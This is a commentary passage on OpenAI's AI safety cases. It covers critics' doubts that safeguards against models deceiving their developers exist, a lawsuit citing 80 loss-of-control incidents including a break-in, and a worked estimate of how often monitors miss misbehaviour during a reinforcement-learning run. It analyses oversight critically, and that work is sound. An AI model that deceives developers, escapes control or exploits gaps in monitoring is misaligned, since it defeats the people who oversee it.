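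Critics mainly worry that a developer will describe safeguards it has not put in place. Once a model reaches a "High" risk rating, OpenAI's policy requires protection against models that deceive their developers during heavy internal use. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that some experts doubt the company implemented this properly, and Fortune had reported similar complaints in February. A safety case that cites a safeguard that is not in place would be wrong even if its argument were coherent. Thezvi objects that none of the four outside assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired say the conditions make it easy for the company to hide what it wants. The researchers are in dispute with OpenAI, but the company can indeed ask for confidential evidence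 to be redacted, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Thezvi welcomes OpenAI's guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about their reliance on lists, and critics of ISO 21448 make a similar complaint about identified hazards. He would also count an attempt as an incident even if something prevented it. That would help with measurement, since attempts should be far more common than escapes, just as late detections are more common than collisions.

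The argument most lacks measured failure rates. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general describes the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That count is hard to interpret without the number of agent runs, just as a count of robotaxi crashes is hard to interpret without the mileage. Eighty incidents would be one in 1,250 if there were 100,000 runs, and one in 1.25 million if there were 100 million. Even the lower rate might be unacceptable if a single incident could do enormous damage.

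Supporters are right that a safety case can stop a bad run, and that is reason enough to require one. But an approved case doesn't show that a run is safe, and the critics are more persuasive on that point without failure rates. METR, another of the four assessors, could supply a first estimate. It will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour, including cases that the company's own monitors may have missed. Suppose METR finds 50 cases, 40 of which the monitors had flagged. The monitors would then appear to catch about 80% of cases, so if they had flagged 400 in the whole run, the true total would be about 500. It would be higher if METR and the monitors tend to miss the same cases.
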